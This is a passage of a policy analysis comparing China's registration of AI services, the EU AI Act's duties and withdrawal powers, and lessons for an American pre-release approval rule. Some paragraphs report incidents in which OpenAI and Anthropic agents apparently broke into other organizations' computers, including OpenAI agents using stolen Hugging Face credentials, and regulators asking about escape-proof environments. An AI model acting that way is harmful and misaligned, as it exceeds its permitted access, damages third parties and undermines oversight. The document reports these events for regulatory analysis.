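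The CAC also acts against products already in use. In July 2026 it announced that the first phase of a campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly bulletin of the law firm Merits and Tree. That is about ten times the number of services and apps on the register in April. Some of the 14,000 may have been registered products that broke other rules, but with a total that large, many products seem to reach users without a serious check.

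### A regulator that answers to the Party

No company can expect to overrule the CAC, so in that sense it is largely independent of the companies, but it is not independent of the country's leaders. It also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission headed by Xi Jinping, and part of its job is to protect the Party's control over information. A company that thought a refusal was political could complain to a court, but the Party also leads the courts.

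Companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax influenced the technical details by helping draft the standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Their involvement doesn't prove regulatory capture, because outside experts would have trouble writing workable tests without the developers. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and their models change quickly.

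Local governments also have an interest in the result. *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), from the Beijing government, presents the city's more than 200 registered models as an economic achievement. The provincial office that checks an application is therefore part of a government that also wants many approvals. Reviewers in a national laboratory wouldn't have that incentive, although the national government might press them to help American companies beat Chinese ones.

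### Whether registration has slowed Chinese developers

China's AI industry has grown quickly under the rule. The country had 602 million generative AI users by December 2025, according to TMTPost's *Number of Generative AI Users in China Hits 602 Mln* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports 55,000 new generative AI companies in the first half of 2026. Chinese developers also make many of the open-weight models that American companies now use.

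An industry can clearly survive a requirement to register before launch, but these figures don't show how fast China's would have grown without one. The gap between the best Chinese and American models doesn't measure the effect of registration either, because Chinese developers have also had trouble buying the most advanced chips.

The rule also lets developers do most of what keeps them competitive while they wait to open a service in China, including training a model, using it internally and selling access to it abroad. The standard defines a service as something a company offers to the public through an interface, so publishing a model's parameters for download doesn't clearly count.

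China's example therefore gives only limited support to the case for an American approval rule. It shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services in a year, but not that a review of dangerous abilities would be as quick, because China's review doesn't test for them. An American rule that also covered training, internal use and open-weight models would delay far more of a developer's work.

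### European duties before release

The EU's AI Act sorts general-purpose models by risk. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the American bills. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and threats to fundamental rights. All but the last two are close to the dangers that the American bills cover and the Chinese tests leave out.

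A developer has to tell the Commission when it knows it is building such a model. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Most of these developers have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to do this, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Under the code, they normally give the Commission a report on a new model by the time they release it, but they don't have to wait for an answer before releasing it.

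The European Commission's AI Office supervises frontier AI models in the EU. It can demand documents, then examine the model, and finally ask the Commission's leadership to act against it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) says these steps are meant to escalate, although an urgent case can move faster.

The regulation reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) gives the Commission powers that CAISI lacks. The Commission can demand a model's parameters, its source code and any level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the examiners were doing, which would help keep test questions secret.

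### How the Commission could withdraw a model

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission "may request" that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent is about 11 days' revenue, so a company with a very popular model might think one such fine worth paying, though it would be openly defying regulators in a market of about 450 million people.

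The Commission can require new safeguards under this article only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A withdrawal needs no such finding and only has to be "necessary and appropriate". EU courts would probably still demand strong evidence, because they require penalties and restrictions to be proportionate. Even so, it is odd that withdrawal, the harshest measure, has the vaguest standard. Drug law, by contrast, defines the "substantial evidence" it requires.

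The Commission can also accept promises from the developer and make them legally binding. Its decision would list the promises and the risk they address. The private talks that ended the controls on Fable 5 produced no such decision.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law. The Commission may already know about a model still in training, so it could in principle do this before release. This is the nearest thing in European law to an FDA refusal, but the Commission has to find a probable violation first, while the FDA can refuse a drug because the company hasn't proved its case.

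These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties did. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the date for general-purpose models, and the Commission's current text of Article 93 shows no amendments. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

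### The first requests

As of early December, the Commission had not publicly used its power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In January 2026, when X's chatbot Grok was producing sexualized images of real people, the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission instead opened an investigation under the EU's law on online platforms.

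The Commission has used its weaker powers. On August 24 its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright. In September a Commission spokesman said that AI companies had to get their models under control and that the Commission could recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

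By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had broken into other organizations' computers, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The office asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't escape.

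Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The exemption fits OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release. It fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well, because that model went on general sale on July 9, about a day before OpenAI's agents began using stolen Hugging Face credentials. If the same test had ended a week earlier, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for the exemption, even though the damage to Hugging Face would have been the same.

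Drafters of an American law could avoid this dispute by stating whether testing counts. The FRONTIER Act does part of this by covering internal use by the largest developers.

### Who examines the models in Brussels

The AI Office is part of the Commission and gets its money from the EU budget, so it doesn't depend on fees from the companies it supervises. But the Commission also promotes European AI, and most of the companies it would act against are American. President Trump has threatened tariffs over European digital rules, so commissioners would know that recalling a leading American model would immediately start a trade dispute.

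The European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Christoph cites a recommendation for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A unit of 36 can investigate a few developers, but it would struggle to clear every frontier model before release.

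The European Commission has appointed a panel of 60 independent scientists who can alert the office to systemic risks. Members serve for two years, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which now assesses OpenAI's models under an agreement with the company. Before the Commission hires outside experts to examine a model, it must consider any contract they had with an AI developer in the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it could exclude many of the few people who know how to do the work. The United States would have the same problem if it hired METR's staff to check Anthropic.

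### What a US gate could borrow

Like the FDA, China reviews models before release, but it doesn't require the FDA's standard of evidence. The EU looks for the more serious dangers but lets models go on sale first.

| | FDA | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | A drug for a stated use | A public service built on a model | The model |
| Main evidence | Clinical trials of benefit and harm | The company's tests of content | The company's assessment of large-scale risks |
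| Reviewer | A federal agency under the president | An internet regulator under the Party | The Commission, with outside experts |
| If officials do nothing | The drug stays off the market | The service stays off the market | The model goes on sale |
| Refusals so far | Regular, with reasons now usually public | Reported, but not published by the CAC | None made public |

China's most useful idea for an American regulator may be its simple standard that companies should disclose which underlying model their service uses. A similar American rule would have revealed the Chinese model behind Anysphere's programming tool from the start. It would cost companies little and help officials find every product affected by a dangerous model.

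China's practice of publishing numerical pass marks is also worth copying, though its specific numbers are not. UK AISI published no pass mark for Claude Mythos Preview, and the White House published none for Fable 5. A Chinese company at least knows the pass mark it must reach, though officials may ask for something more.

But American courts would almost certainly strike down refusals based on many of the grounds on China's list, such as harm to the national image. China's example is a warning because officials who control the tests for dangerous models could add political questions later. A US law could reduce that risk by listing the permitted grounds for refusal and leaving out opinions.

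An American law could adopt the EU's rules on access and on experts' conflicts of interest with few changes, because both governments need to examine the same models. The EU's experience is less useful for judging whether a withdrawal power is enough without prior approval, because the power is only four months old and no company has had to choose between obeying a withdrawal order and paying the fine.

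Distance also limits what the Commission can do. If it withdraws an American model, Europeans lose access, but the developer can keep training it, using it internally and selling it elsewhere. A US regulator could reach the company's offices and data centers. It could also stop a test or a training run, which would have mattered more to Hugging Face than withdrawing the model from the European market.
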